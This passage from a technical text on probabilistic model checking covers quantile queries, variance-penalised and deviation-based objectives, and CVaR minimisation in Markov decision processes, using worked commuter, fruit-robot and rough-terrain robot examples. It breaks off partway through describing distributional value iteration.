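Lacerda and colleagues gave their care-home robot a fixed deadline and computed its chance of meeting it. Designers often need the opposite calculation: they know how reliable the system has to be and want to know how much time or energy that takes. Ummels and Baier learned from the operating-systems group in their department that this was a natural question to ask, and they knew of no earlier work on it in model checking. They give two examples:

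- Several processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. Within what time does a given process get access with probability above 0.9, in whatever order the processes take their steps?
- A platform has to complete a set of tasks. How much energy must it start with to have more than a 98% chance of finishing them all, even in the worst case?

In their notation, the two queries are

$$P_{>0.9}(wait\ U_{\le ?}\ crit) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{>0.98}(true\ U_{\le ?}\ tasks\_completed).$$

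The subscript on U limits the reward that a run may accumulate. An ordinary reward-bounded query returns the probability for a given limit, whereas a quantile query returns the smallest limit at which the probability reaches a given value.

In a DTMC, one can read the answer from the distribution, as with the delivery robot's battery. An MDP has a different distribution for each policy, and the best policy can change with the limit.

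### A commuter with a deadline

Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, illustrate this with an employee who can travel to work in three ways:

- Cycling always takes 45 minutes.
- Driving takes 1 minute to set off, and then 20, 30 or 70 minutes depending on traffic. *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (2016), which uses the same example, gives these times probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.
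- The station is 2 minutes away and the train ride takes 35 minutes. The train is on time with probability 0.9. If it is late, the employee can wait 3 minutes, after which it comes with probability 0.9, or take 2 minutes to go back home. If it still hasn't come, the same choice arises again.

Driving has the lowest mean travel time, 33 minutes. But it takes 71 minutes on one day in ten, so an employee who has to arrive within 40 minutes on 95% of days can't rely on the car. Randour and colleagues point out that taking the train, and waiting for it as long as necessary, meets the 40-minute deadline with probability 0.99. The trip takes 37 minutes if the train is on time and 40 if it comes after one wait.

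The employee can do better still by going home and driving if the train hasn't come after one wait. By then 5 minutes have passed and a later train would arrive too late, but driving still meets the deadline in light or medium traffic, with arrival after 28 or 38 minutes. This raises the probability of arriving on time to 0.99 + 0.01 · 0.9 = 0.999. The mean is 37.3 minutes, a little over 4 minutes longer than driving every day.

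This policy has to track how much time has passed. When the train is late, the employee should wait if 2 minutes have gone by and leave if 5 have, but a memoryless policy would make the same choice in both cases.

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) uses an even smaller example of the same effect to correct the intuition that a good policy always prefers the lower cost. A project has a budget of 5. Its first stage costs 1 or 3, with equal probability. For the second stage, the manager can either pay 3 for certain or gamble on a cost of 1 or 6, again with equal probability. Always paying 3 keeps the project within budget half the time, and so does always gambling. The best policy is to pay 3 if the first stage cost 1 and gamble if it cost 3, which keeps the project within budget three times in four. The gamble costs more on average, but once the first stage has cost 3,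 it is the only way to stay within budget.

### Working up from a budget of zero

To find the smallest sufficient budget, a program computes the best probability of success for budgets of 0, 1, 2 and so on, until it passes the threshold. Let p(s, i) be the highest probability of completing the task from state s with i units left. It is 1 if the task is already complete. Otherwise,

$$p(s,i) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\; p\big(s',\, i - r(s,a)\big),$$

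where an action that costs more than i counts as 0. If every action costs something, the right-hand side contains only smaller budgets, for which the program already has the values. Actions with reward 0 leave the budget unchanged, so the program has to solve a system of equations for the states they connect. Ummels and Baier write the whole calculation as a linear program, with one variable for each state and budget.

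For the commuter, let H(i) be the best probability from home with i minutes left, and W(i) the best probability at the station when the train is late. The calculation for a 40-minute deadline uses three smaller budgets:

- H(33) = 0.9, by driving.
- W(35) = H(33) = 0.9, because going home takes 2 minutes and it is too late to wait for a train.
- W(38) = 0.9 + 0.1 · W(35) = 0.99, by waiting 3 minutes.

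The result is H(40) = 0.9 + 0.1 · W(38) = 0.999. Repeating this for every deadline gives the following table:

| Deadline in minutes | Best probability | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0 | any |
| 21–30 | 0.2 | drive |
| 31–36 | 0.9 | drive |
| 37–39 | 0.99 | take the train, but go home and drive if it is late |
| 40–42 | 0.999 | take the train, wait once if necessary, then go home and drive |
| 43–44 | 0.9999 | take the train, wait twice if necessary, then go home and drive |
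| 45 or more | 1 | cycle |

An employee who wants to be on time on 95% of days can therefore promise to arrive within 37 minutes. Keeping that promise requires a different policy from the one for 40 minutes, which gets the employee to work within 37 minutes on only about 90% of days.

The table also doesn't show how late the other trips are. With the policy for 40 minutes, one trip in a thousand takes 78 minutes, and a planner that only maximises the chance of being on time does not account for this delay. CVaR, covered below, addresses this.

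### Some policy or every policy

The employee chooses how to travel, so a deadline is achievable if *some* policy meets it often enough. A process waiting for a shared resource cannot control the order in which the other processes move, so it needs a time limit that holds under *every* policy. The program computes this limit by replacing the maximum in the equation with a minimum.

The two answers can be far apart. For the commuter and a probability of 0.95, the quantile is 37 minutes if at least one policy has to meet the deadline and 71 minutes if every policy has to. An employer who doesn't know how the commuter will travel has to use 71 minutes, because the commuter may drive and hit heavy traffic.

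### Why the search ends

If no budget is sufficient, the search would go on forever. The program therefore starts by computing q, the highest probability of completing the task with an unlimited budget. If the query asks for a probability above p and q is no higher than p, the quantile is infinite. Otherwise, Ummels and Baier prove that it is at most

$$k \cdot n \cdot c \cdot m^n, \qquad k = \max\big(\lceil -\ln(q-p)\rceil,\, 1\big).$$

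Here n is the number of states where the task is unfinished, c is the largest reward, and m is the largest denominator among the transition probabilities.

The proof considers a policy that achieves q. From any state where success is still possible, some path leads to the target without visiting a state twice. This path has at most n steps, so it uses at most nc units of budget and has probability at least 1/mⁿ. With each additional nc units of budget, at least that fraction of the undecided runs is therefore decided. After k · mⁿ such additions, the undecided fraction is below e⁻ᵏ, which is small enough that the probability must pass p.

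The bound is usually far too high. The delivery robot has four unfinished states, a largest reward of 12 and a largest denominator of 10. For p = 0.9, the bound is therefore 3 · 4 · 12 · 10⁴ = 1,440,000 units, but the search ends at 13.

Ummels and Baier found no such bound for one type of query, which requires the probability of success to be *at least* p under every policy, where p is exactly the lowest probability of eventual success under any policy. Suppose a policy can choose between two routes. One succeeds immediately half the time and otherwise never. The other always succeeds eventually, but has only a 1% chance of success per unit of budget. The lowest probability of ever succeeding is therefore 1/2. For every policy to reach 1/2 within the budget, the slow route needs 69 units. If its chance per unit is 0.1%, it needs 693. Ummels and Baier give an example in which the required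 budget grows in the same way while the number of states stays the same.

DTMCs allow a much faster method. Once the program has the probability of getting from each state to each other state with a total reward of exactly r, it can multiply and add these probabilities to get the same information for 2r. Twenty doublings are enough to reach a budget of a million, and a binary search then finds the quantile. This method requires rewards of 0 or 1, so the program first splits larger rewards into single units. The method doesn't work for MDPs, because the best action in the first half of a run depends on how much budget will be left for the second half.

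### Budgets that might be enough and budgets that always are

Two thresholds are much easier. A query for a probability above 0 asks for the smallest budget that could possibly be enough, and a query for probability 1 asks for one that is enough with certainty. For both, it matters only which transitions are possible and not how likely they are. Ummels and Baier solve them with a search that resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths:

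1. Give every target state the value 0.
2. Take the smallest value v that the search hasn't processed yet.
3. Find the states without a value whose next step leads to states with values of at most v. For probability 1 the step must lead there with certainty, and for a probability above 0 it only has to be possible. Steps through states with reward 0 don't count.
4. Give each of these states v plus its own reward, and go back to step 2.

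States that never receive a value have an infinite quantile. For the delivery robot, the clear aisle gets 2 and the blocked aisle gets 12. If success only has to be possible, the shelf gets 2 and the dock gets 3, the smallest budget that can suffice for a trip. If success has to be certain, the shelf gets 12 because the aisle may be blocked. The dock never gets a value because no finite budget covers every possible wait for an order.

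The running time is polynomial in the size of the model and doesn't depend on how large the rewards are, because the algorithm does no arithmetic except addition.

One can also minimise the mean subject to a strict limit. Suppose the commuter must be certain to arrive within 60 minutes. Driving can take 71 minutes and the train can be delayed indefinitely, but cycling always meets the limit. Randour and colleagues track the time already spent, delete every action after which the commuter could no longer guarantee arrival within 60 minutes, and minimise the mean travel time over the remaining actions. The resulting policy takes the train but switches to the bicycle after repeated delays. It never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37.3, compared with 45 for cycling every day.

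### Limits on both time and money

A commuter may also care about the fare. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) shows how to compute a single policy that meets several such limits, each with its own probability. In its example, a bus ride takes 30 minutes and costs $3, but 30% of the time it leaves the commuter back at home. A taxi takes 10 minutes and costs $20, and crashes 1% of the time. The commuter wants at least 80% of trips to take no more than 40 minutes and at least 50% to cost no more than $10.

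| Policy | Within 40 minutes | Within $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the taxi | 99% | 0% |
| Always the bus | 70% | 97.3% |
| Bus once, then the taxi | 99.7% | 70% |
| Bus with probability 3/5, taxi with probability 2/5 | 88.7% | 50.9% |

Neither the bus nor the taxi alone meets both limits. Trying the bus once and then taking a taxi does, but the commuter has to remember whether the bus has already failed. A policy that makes a new random choice each time needs no memory. The best policy for a query with several limits may need both memory and random choices, whereas a query with a single limit never requires randomness.

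The two requirements apply separately, so a policy could meet them even if only 30% of trips are both fast enough and cheap enough. A commuter who wants both on the same trip has to ask for the probability that a trip meets both conditions.

The method solves these queries by recording in each state the time and money spent so far. Each requirement then becomes a set of states to reach with a given probability, and a linear program finds a policy that satisfies all the requirements. This requires that the totals never decrease. Randour and colleagues report that if a query has several kinds of cost, which can be positive or negative, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

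In another version of the example, the commuter doesn't know which model applies, because the trains may be on strike and an accident may have blocked the highway, with no warning of either. A single policy must get the commuter to work with probability 0.95 within 40 minutes if the trains are running, 50 if there is only a strike, and 75 if there is also an accident. Under one such policy, the commuter goes to the station and waits at most twice before running home to drive, then leaves the highway for a longer road after failing twice to make progress. The probability of arriving on time is at least 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99 in the three cases. This guarantee is stronger than one based on average conditions, but it covers only the situations the designer listed.

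### The cost of large budgets

The level-by-level method takes time proportional to the budget. A budget of a million can be written in only 20 binary digits, but the program has to work through a million levels. Stating a battery's capacity in joules instead of kilojoules adds three decimal digits and multiplies the work by 1,000. An algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial if its running time is polynomial in the value of a number but not in its number of digits.

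Haase and Kiefer investigated whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth. They considered the problem of deciding whether the cost meets a given condition with at least a given probability, with all numbers written in binary. The condition can be a single upper limit or a combination, such as "at most 10, or between 20 and 30".

| Model | Complexity |
|---|---|
| DTMC without cycles | PP-complete |
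| Any DTMC | in PSPACE, and hard for PosSLP |
| MDP without cycles | PSPACE-complete |
| Any MDP | EXP-complete |

The class PP contains all of NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for even the simplest of these models would show that P = NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number, which is hard because the intermediate numbers can become very large. EXP-complete problems are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

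The results for models without cycles hold even for a single upper limit. This case is hard for an MDP because spending less is not always better. Haase and Kiefer construct a model in which each unit of cost adds a small chance of finishing at once. The best policy then tries to spend as much of the budget as possible without exceeding it, which amounts to solving a difficult puzzle about which numbers add up to a given total. For MDPs with cycles, they left open whether a single upper limit is as hard as a combination of limits.

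A quantile query isn't much harder than checking one budget, because a binary search needs only a moderate number of checks. The simplest way to reduce the computation is to measure energy in a coarser unit. If a designer rounds the energy used in each step up to the next multiple of 100 joules, the computed budget is still sufficient, though it may be larger than necessary.

### Programs for quantile queries

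Baier's group in Dresden extended the approach to systems that both use energy and produce something of value. *Energy-Utility Quantiles* is about finding the least energy a system needs to deliver more than a required amount of utility with a given probability. Haase and Kiefer describe the group's experimental results as satisfying, although the worst-case running time is exponential. The group later added quantile queries to its own extension of PRISM.

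The traditional way to handle a budget is to record the amount spent in the state, as Lacerda and colleagues did with elapsed time. A model with 10,000 states and limits of 100 on both time and energy can then grow to about 104 million states. As Hensel and colleagues explain, Storm instead keeps the original model and checks it repeatedly, once for each remaining budget. For the orchard game and a limit of 20 rounds, the query is

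```
Pmax=? [ F{"rounds"}<=20 "PlayersWon" ]
```

Volk and colleagues note that the policies for such queries depend on the history of the run and that Storm represents them as finite-state machines, which can be very large.

In *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2020) extend this method to several budgets at once. Their program works through the combinations of remaining budgets from the smallest up, and solves each one using only the results of earlier ones. In tests with a two-hour limit, the traditional approach used up to 36 GB of memory on the cases it completed, while the new one used at most 5 GB. The new method was also faster on most models, but the traditional approach was sometimes faster when the budgets were small, because the new method also analyses states that a run can't be in with that much budget left.

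Numerical errors can accumulate with this method because each level uses approximate results from the levels below it. To keep the error in the final probability to at most ε for a single budget b, the program should solve each level to within ε/(b + 1). For example, with a budget of 999 and a final error of at most one in a million, the error at each level should be at most one in a billion.

With two budgets, the answer to a quantile query can be several pairs of numbers. Suppose the bus-and-taxi commuter wants at least an 80% chance of arriving within both a time limit and a spending limit. Ten minutes and $20 are enough if she takes a taxi, and 60 minutes and $6 are enough if she tries the bus up to twice. Neither pair is smaller in both time and money, and every other sufficient pair is at least as large as one of these in both. The program can compute the two pairs, but the commuter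 has to decide whether saving 50 minutes is worth another $14.

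## Policies that turn down reward to keep variance low

A deadline or a budget limits how bad a run may get. A designer who wants runs to be alike can instead penalise variance. Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, apply to MDPs an idea from finance, where Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 to judge investments by the mean and variance of their returns. The variance-penalised expectation of a policy is

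$$E(X) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(X),$$

where λ > 0 sets how much average reward the designer will give up for less variation. This form suits rewards one wants more of. For costs, the score to maximise is −E(X) − λ Var(X).

Suppose that on half of all days, rain stops a fruit-picking robot before it has picked anything. On dry days, it has picked 10 crates by noon and can pick 10 more in the afternoon with no risk.

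| Policy | Mean | Variance | Score at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at noon | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Keep picking | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The robot that stops at noon scores better, although it never picks more fruit than the other robot and picks half as much on average. Even one extra crate would lower its score to 2.475. Stopping at noon gives the better score for every λ above 1/15.

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an early warning that after unexpectedly large rewards, a decision maker may seek losses to keep the variance small. With costs, the same effect leads to waste. If the delivery robot could burn 10 extra units of charge whenever the aisle is clear, its mean cost would rise from 5 to 14, but its variance would fall from 11 to 2. For any λ above 1, the wasteful policy scores better.

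The value of λ also depends on the unit of reward, because variance is in squared units. If a crate weighs 20 kilograms, λ = 0.1 per crate corresponds to 0.005 per kilogram. A designer who changes the unit and forgets to change λ may get a different policy.

### Why value iteration fails

For a fixed policy, the variance can be found by solving a linear system, as it was for the delivery robot. Optimising the variance over policies is much harder. Value iteration finds the best mean because the best mean from a state depends only on the best means from its successors, which isn't true of variance.

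Mannor and Tsitsiklis show this with a two-step model. The first step earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second, the policy chooses between earning 0 and earning 1, both for certain. Either choice has a variance of 0 from that point on, so comparing only the remaining variances does not favor either one. But a policy that always makes the same choice has a total variance of 1/4, while a policy that earns 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 has a total variance of 0 because its total is always 1.

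The policy therefore has to remember the reward so far. Even with this memory, value iteration fails, because variance measures distance from the mean and the mean depends on every run, so the best choice in one run depends on what happens in the others. On dry days, the fruit robot stops at noon because it picks nothing on rainy days. If it could pick 20 crates in a greenhouse whenever it rained, it should keep picking after noon on dry days, since every day would then yield 20 crates.

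Replanning may therefore change the robot's plan. A program that recalculated at noon, counting only the afternoon's crates, would find that working adds 10 crates with no uncertainty, and would send the robot back to work.

### Least variance at the best mean

One version of the problem is easy. Piribauer and colleagues show how to find, among all policies with the best mean, one with the least variance:

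1. Compute the best mean μ(s) from every state s.
2. Delete every action that doesn't achieve it.
3. Set V to 0 at the goal, and for every other state solve

$$V(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\Big[\big(r(s,a) + \mu(s') - \mu(s)\big)^2 + V(s')\Big].$$

After step 2, all remaining policies have the same mean from every state, so a choice in one branch no longer affects the mean for the others. The squared term acts as an ordinary penalty for each step, and minimising its expected total minimises the variance. All three steps take polynomial time, and the resulting policy needs no memory or random choices.

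The hospital robot's two routes both take ten minutes on average, so this method selects the steady route. But if the risky route took 9.99 minutes on average, step 2 would delete the steady one. A program that only approximates the means also needs a rule for when to treat two of them as equal.

### What the best trade-off looks like

With a penalty λ, the program has to compare policies with different means. Piribauer and colleagues prove that, if rewards are non-negative, some optimal policy makes no random choices. Suppose a policy follows plan A with probability p and plan B otherwise. Its mean is the weighted average of the two means, but its variance is

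$$p\,\mathrm{Var}_A + (1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}_B + p(1-p)(E_A - E_B)^2 .$$

The last term is never negative, so the mixture can't score better than both plans. A fruit robot that tosses a coin at noon has a mean of 7.5 and a variance of 68.75, so it scores 0.625, compared with 2.5 for always stopping. The proof uses this argument to remove a policy's random choices one at a time.

Random choices can help if the designer sets a strict limit on variance instead of penalizing it. Mannor and Tsitsiklis consider two actions, one whose reward has mean and variance 0 and another whose reward has mean and variance 1. A variance limit of 1/2 rules out always choosing the second action. Choosing it with a probability of up to about 0.29 stays within the limit and gives a higher expected reward than always choosing the first.

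One can also calculate roughly when extra reward starts to hurt. Suppose a share q of runs have accumulated w, and each can earn a small extra amount d. The mean over all runs, μ, rises by qd, and the variance rises by about 2q(w − μ)d. The extra reward therefore lowers the score once

$$w > \mu + \frac{1}{2\lambda}.$$

For λ = 0.1, the limit is 5 above the mean. On dry days, the fruit robot that stops at noon has 10 crates, which is exactly the limit because its mean is 5.

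Piribauer and colleagues prove a general version of this: there is a bound K such that, once a run has accumulated reward K, every optimal policy keeps the expected further reward as low as possible. If a policy didn't, switching to the lowest further reward would reduce the mean slightly but reduce the variance by an amount that grows with K. They choose K large enough for the drop in variance to outweigh the drop in mean. Beyond K, the policy can follow the three-step method above, applied to the lowest mean instead of the highest.

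In their example, a run earns one unit at a time and stops with probability 1/2 before each unit. Once it stops, the policy may take one more guaranteed unit. If the policy always takes this unit, the mean and the variance are both 2, so the score at λ = 1 is 0. The best threshold rule takes it only if the run has earned less than 2. This rule turns down the unit on a quarter of all runs and gives a mean of 1.75, a variance of about 1.19 and a score of 0.56. The proven bound is far higher than necessary. For a four-state model of the process, the formula for K gives more than 8,000.

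### The cost of finding it

The policy only needs to track the reward up to K, so a program can record that reward in the state. This leaves finitely many deterministic policies, and the algorithm by Piribauer and colleagues checks each one and keeps the best. K can be exponentially large in the size of the model, so the algorithm needs exponential space.

Deciding whether any policy reaches a given score is in NEXPTIME, because a nondeterministic machine can guess a policy and check its score in exponential time. The problem is also EXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. The proof reduces from deciding whether some policy makes the total reward exactly T on every run, which Haase and Kiefer had shown to be hard. The reduction adds a coin toss at the start that ends half the runs immediately with a reward of T. If λ is large enough, a policy can score T only if its reward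 has no variance, so the other runs must also earn exactly T.

Nobody has closed the gap between the two bounds. For many similar problems, recording the reward in the state leads to a linear program, but here the square of the mean makes the constraints quadratic. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, October 2026) still lists the same bounds. It also proves that the problem becomes undecidable if the policy can't observe the exact state, as with a robot that has unreliable sensors.

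The problem is also hard when the number of steps is fixed. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove NP-hardness with a model in which half the runs earn nothing, and in the other half the policy adds each number in a list to the reward or subtracts it. To have zero variance, the policy must make the total zero, which means dividing the list into two groups with equal sums. This is a classic hard problem, though fast algorithms exist for it when the numbers are small.

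### Guessing the mean

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, offer a practical method for tasks with a fixed number of steps. For any number y, the mean of (X − y)² is at least Var(X), and the two are equal when y is the mean of X. One can therefore guess y and maximise

$$E\big[X - \lambda (X-y)^2\big].$$

For a fixed y, this is an ordinary MDP problem once the state includes the reward so far. The program sets y to the current policy's mean reward, finds the best policy for that y, and repeats until nothing changes.

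The score never falls, but the search can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. With λ = 0.09, the fruit robot scores 2.75 if it stops at noon and 1 if it keeps picking. If the search starts from "keep picking", then y = 10. On a dry day, stopping with 10 crates is then worth 10 and continuing to 20 is worth 20 − 0.09 · 100 = 11, so the search stays with the worse policy. Starting from several values of y reduces this risk. In Xia and Yu's experiments, the method found the global optimum for investment and queueing problems, but only local optima for inventory management.

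*Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) covers a wider class of objectives, which may depend on the whole distribution of the accumulated reward. It makes dynamic programming work again by using a larger, "lifted" MDP. Such constructions can be impractical to compute with. Xia and Yu call a related one intractable because each of its states is a probability distribution over the original states.

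### When variance is the right measure

Penalizing variance makes sense when results that are too high cause as much trouble as results that are too low. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a machine that deposits material on components that should all be alike. Piribauer and colleagues mention energy grids, where surplus energy is difficult to store. A shuttle robot that should arrive at regular intervals is a similar case, since arriving early can be as inconvenient as arriving late. For these systems, the designer may want a policy that turns down reward when a run is going well.

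For a fixed target, such as an arrival every ten minutes, it is better to penalise the squared distance from the target than from the mean. Xia and Yu solve this problem for a single y, so there is no need to search for y.

Penalising variance can also be harmless when more reward is always better, provided the reward is close to normally distributed. Piribauer and colleagues note that, for normally distributed returns, maximising the score is equivalent to maximising a standard exponential utility function, under which more is always better. The fruit robot's yield is far from normally distributed, and so is the delivery robot's cost, which has two peaks.

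### Penalties that leave good runs alone

Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, looked for a penalty that discourages bad runs without discouraging further reward on good ones. They replaced the variance with each of the following:

- **Semi-variance** is the mean squared shortfall below the mean. Results above the mean count as 0.
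- **Mean absolute deviation** is the mean distance from the mean, without squaring.
- **One-sided absolute deviation** is the mean shortfall below the mean, also without squaring.
- **Threshold shortfall** is the mean shortfall below a number t that the designer chooses.

The table compares them for the fruit robot and for models in general.

| Penalty | Fruit robot stops at noon if | Safe in every model if | Finding the best policy |
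|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | λ > 0.067 | never | exponential space |
| Semi-variance | λ > 0.133 | never | not studied |
| Mean absolute deviation | λ > 1 | λ ≤ 1/2 | quadratic program of exponential size |
| One-sided absolute deviation | λ > 2 | λ ≤ 1 | quadratic program of exponential size |
| Threshold shortfall | never | always | time polynomial in model size and t |

Replacing variance with semi-variance keeps the fruit robot picking only if λ is below about 0.133. At λ = 0.1, picking scores 5 and stopping scores 3.75, but at λ = 0.2 the scores are 0 and 2.5, so the robot stops. Extra fruit on dry days raises the mean, which puts the rainy days further below it and increases the semi-variance. A smaller λ doesn't solve the problem in general, because the limit falls to 0.0133 with ten times as many crates.

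With semi-variance, the best policy may also have to choose at random. In an example from Baier and colleagues, the policy can take a reward of 40 for certain or gamble on 0 or 100 with equal probability. At λ = 0.01, the best policy gambles about 21% of the time.

Absolute deviation is in the same unit as the reward, so a limit on λ can hold for every model. Suppose a share p of runs have already earned at least the highest achievable mean, and each can earn x more on average. The overall mean then rises by px. The extra reward adds at most px to the mean absolute deviation by moving these runs further from the mean, and at most another px by moving the mean away from other runs. The deviation therefore rises by at most 2px. If λ ≤ 1/2, the penalty rises by no more than the mean does, so the extra reward never lowers the score.

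When λ is above 1/2, there is no such guarantee. If only one day in ten were dry, the fruit robot's mean absolute deviation would be 1.8 times its mean, and every extra crate would lower the score for λ above 0.56. The limit for the one-sided version is twice as high because deviations above and below the mean balance, so the one-sided deviation is half of the full one.

The best policy may need random choices, and computing the absolute deviation is PP-hard even for a DTMC without cycles, whereas the variance can be found by solving a linear system. The hardness proof compares the mean distance of X from t with its mean distance from t + 1/2. For whole-number rewards, the first minus the second is Pr(X > t) − 1/2, so a fast algorithm for absolute deviations would also give these probabilities quickly, and computing them is known to be hard.

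The threshold shortfall is simpler. Its score, X − λ · max(t − X, 0), increases with X on every run, so turning down free reward never helps, for any λ. A program records the reward so far, up to t, and treats the change in score at each step as an ordinary reward. The best policy needs no random choices. The method also works for costs above a budget t, with each unit beyond t counted as 1 + λ units. However, the running time is only pseudo-polynomial, and deciding whether the mean score reaches a given value is PP-hard even for a DTMC without cycles. As with absolute deviation, the proof shows that a fast algorithm for this problem could also compute probabilities such as Pr(X ≥ t).

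Baier and colleagues built prototypes for the mean absolute deviation and the threshold shortfall, using PRISM and the optimisation program Gurobi. For the shortfall, they added a reward counter to PRISM's models of a leader election protocol. The largest model grew from 18 million states to 240 million with t = 13, and took about 40 minutes to solve. The quadratic programs for absolute deviation took less than 200 seconds, but the models had at most about 200,000 states. The experiments measured only running times, and Baier and colleagues left open whether the resulting policies behave sensibly in real applications.

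With the threshold method, the designer has to choose t in advance. CVaR also never penalises extra reward, but its cut-off comes from the reward distribution.

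## Limiting the worst outcomes for a robot on rough ground

A robot that has to cross rough ground can drive through mud, which always slows it down, or over nails, which usually do no harm but are sometimes expensive. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues use this choice to introduce their method for minimising CVaR in an MDP. Their robot has to visit a place g₁ and then a place g₂. A step costs 1 on ordinary ground and 3 in mud. On nails, a step has a 20% chance of costing 5. Obstacles cost 35, so it nearly always pays to drive round them. The two queries are

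$$R^{E(cost)}_{\min=?}[\,F(g_1 \wedge F\, g_2)\,] \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^{\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.7}(cost)}_{\min=?}[\,F(g_1 \wedge F\, g_2)\,].$$

The left query asks for the lowest mean cost, and the right one for the lowest average over the worst 30% of runs.

The two queries lead to different routes. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues draw the least-mean route in purple, the colour of the nails on their map, and the least-CVaR route in orange, the colour of the mud. If the robot always moves as intended, a route over mud and ordinary ground has the same cost on every run. The cost of a route over nails varies between runs, because each bad step adds to the total.

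### Why the length of the path matters

If a bad step on nails costs 5 in total and a good step costs 1, one cell of nails costs 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 5 = 1.8 on average, less than the 3 for mud. But the worst 30% of runs consist of the 20% with a bad step and another 10% with a good one, so the CVaR for a single cell of nails is (0.2 · 5 + 0.1 · 1) / 0.3 = 3.67, which is higher than for a single cell of mud.

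| Cells to cross | Mud | Nails, mean | Nails, CVaR at level 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 6.53 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 8.49 |
| 10 | 30 | 18 | 24.15 |

Mud is still better over two cells, but nails are better over three or more. The CVaR of the nails grows by less than 3.67 per cell because a run with one bad step usually has good steps as well. A program therefore has to compare whole paths, rather than single cells, to choose the terrain.

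The crossover also depends on the level and on small details of the model. At level 0.9, nails become the better choice only with seven or more cells. At level 0.7, if a bad step adds 5 to the ordinary 1, nails are better with six or more.

### A plan that depends on luck

So far the robot has stayed on one terrain. If it can choose again at each cell, it can do better. These are four policies for crossing two cells:

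| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | CVaR at level 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud twice | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nails twice | 2 (64%), 6 (32%), 10 (4%) | 3.6 | 6.53 |
| One of each | 4 (80%), 8 (20%) | 4.8 | 6.67 |
| Nails first, then mud after a good step or nails after a bad one | 4 (80%), 6 (16%), 10 (4%) | 4.56 | 5.87 |

The last policy has both a lower CVaR and a lower mean than mud alone. After a bad step, the robot takes another risk because the run is already among the worst 30%, where only the average cost matters, and nails have a lower average cost than mud. After a good step, the robot can use mud to make sure that the run stays out of the worst 30%.

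Like the commuter's best policy for a deadline, a policy that minimises CVaR generally has to remember how much the run has cost.

### Turning the tail into a budget

CVaR is awkward to optimise directly, because which runs count as the worst depends on the policy. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues use a formula from finance, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, that replaces the tail with a budget b:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_b \Big\{\, b + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E\big([X-b]^+\big) \Big\}.$$

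Here [X − b]⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget, or 0 if it doesn't.

To see why this works, let b be the α-quantile. Every run in the worst 1 − α share costs b plus its excess over b, and no other run has any excess. The average cost over the worst share is therefore b plus the expected excess across all runs divided by 1 − α, which is the expression in the brackets. Runs that cost exactly b have no excess, so the formula holds regardless of which of them are counted in the worst share.

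Any other budget gives a value at least as high. Raising b by a small amount d adds d to the first term and subtracts about d · Pr(X > b)/(1 − α) from the second. This lowers the value while more than a 1 − α share of runs exceed the budget and raises it once fewer do.

The program can now minimise over budgets and policies together. For a fixed b, it looks for the policy with the smallest expected excess, which is an ordinary expected cost as long as the state records how much of the budget is left. For the two cells, the results are:

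| Budget b | Policy with the least excess | Expected excess | b + excess / 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nails twice | 1.60 | 7.33 |
| 3 | nails twice | 1.24 | 7.13 |
| 4 | nails, then mud after a good step or nails after a bad one | 0.56 | 5.87 |
| 5 | the same | 0.36 | 6.20 |
| 6 | mud twice | 0 | 6.00 |

The lowest value is 5.87, at b = 4. With this budget, a good first step leaves 3 units, which is exactly enough for mud, while another cell of nails would exceed the budget by 2 units one time in five. A bad first step already exceeds the budget by 1 unit. Every further unit then adds to the excess, so the robot should take the terrain with the lower mean.

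The expected excess is the cost version of the previous section's threshold shortfall, with the threshold now found by the minimisation.

### A distribution in every state

Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, such as the lowest mean cost from there to the goal. Distributional value iteration, which Elsayed-Aly and colleagues adapt from reinforcement learning, stores a whole distribution of the remaining cost. The version that minimises the mean works as follows:

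1. Give every state a distribution with all its probability at 0.
2. For each action in each unfinished state, mix the successors' distributions in proportion to the transition probabilities, and shift the result up by the cost of the action.
3. Project this onto a form that fits into a fixed amount of memory.
4. In each state, choose the action whose distribution has the lowest mean, and store that distribution.
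5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no state's distribution changes by more than a threshold.

Steps 2 and 3 apply the distributional Bellman equation,

$$\eta(s,a) = \mathrm{proj}\Big( r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\mu_{s'} \Big),$$

where μ_{s′} is the stored distribution for state s′. For the delivery robot at its shelf, with a clear aisle that costs 2 units and a blocked one that costs 12, this gives a cost of 2 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1. Ordinary value iteration would keep only the mean, 3.

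The projection is necessary because mixing and shifting can produce more and more different values. The method can store a distribution in two forms, both made up of m points called atoms:

- In the **categorical** form, the atoms are evenly spaced and each has its own probability.
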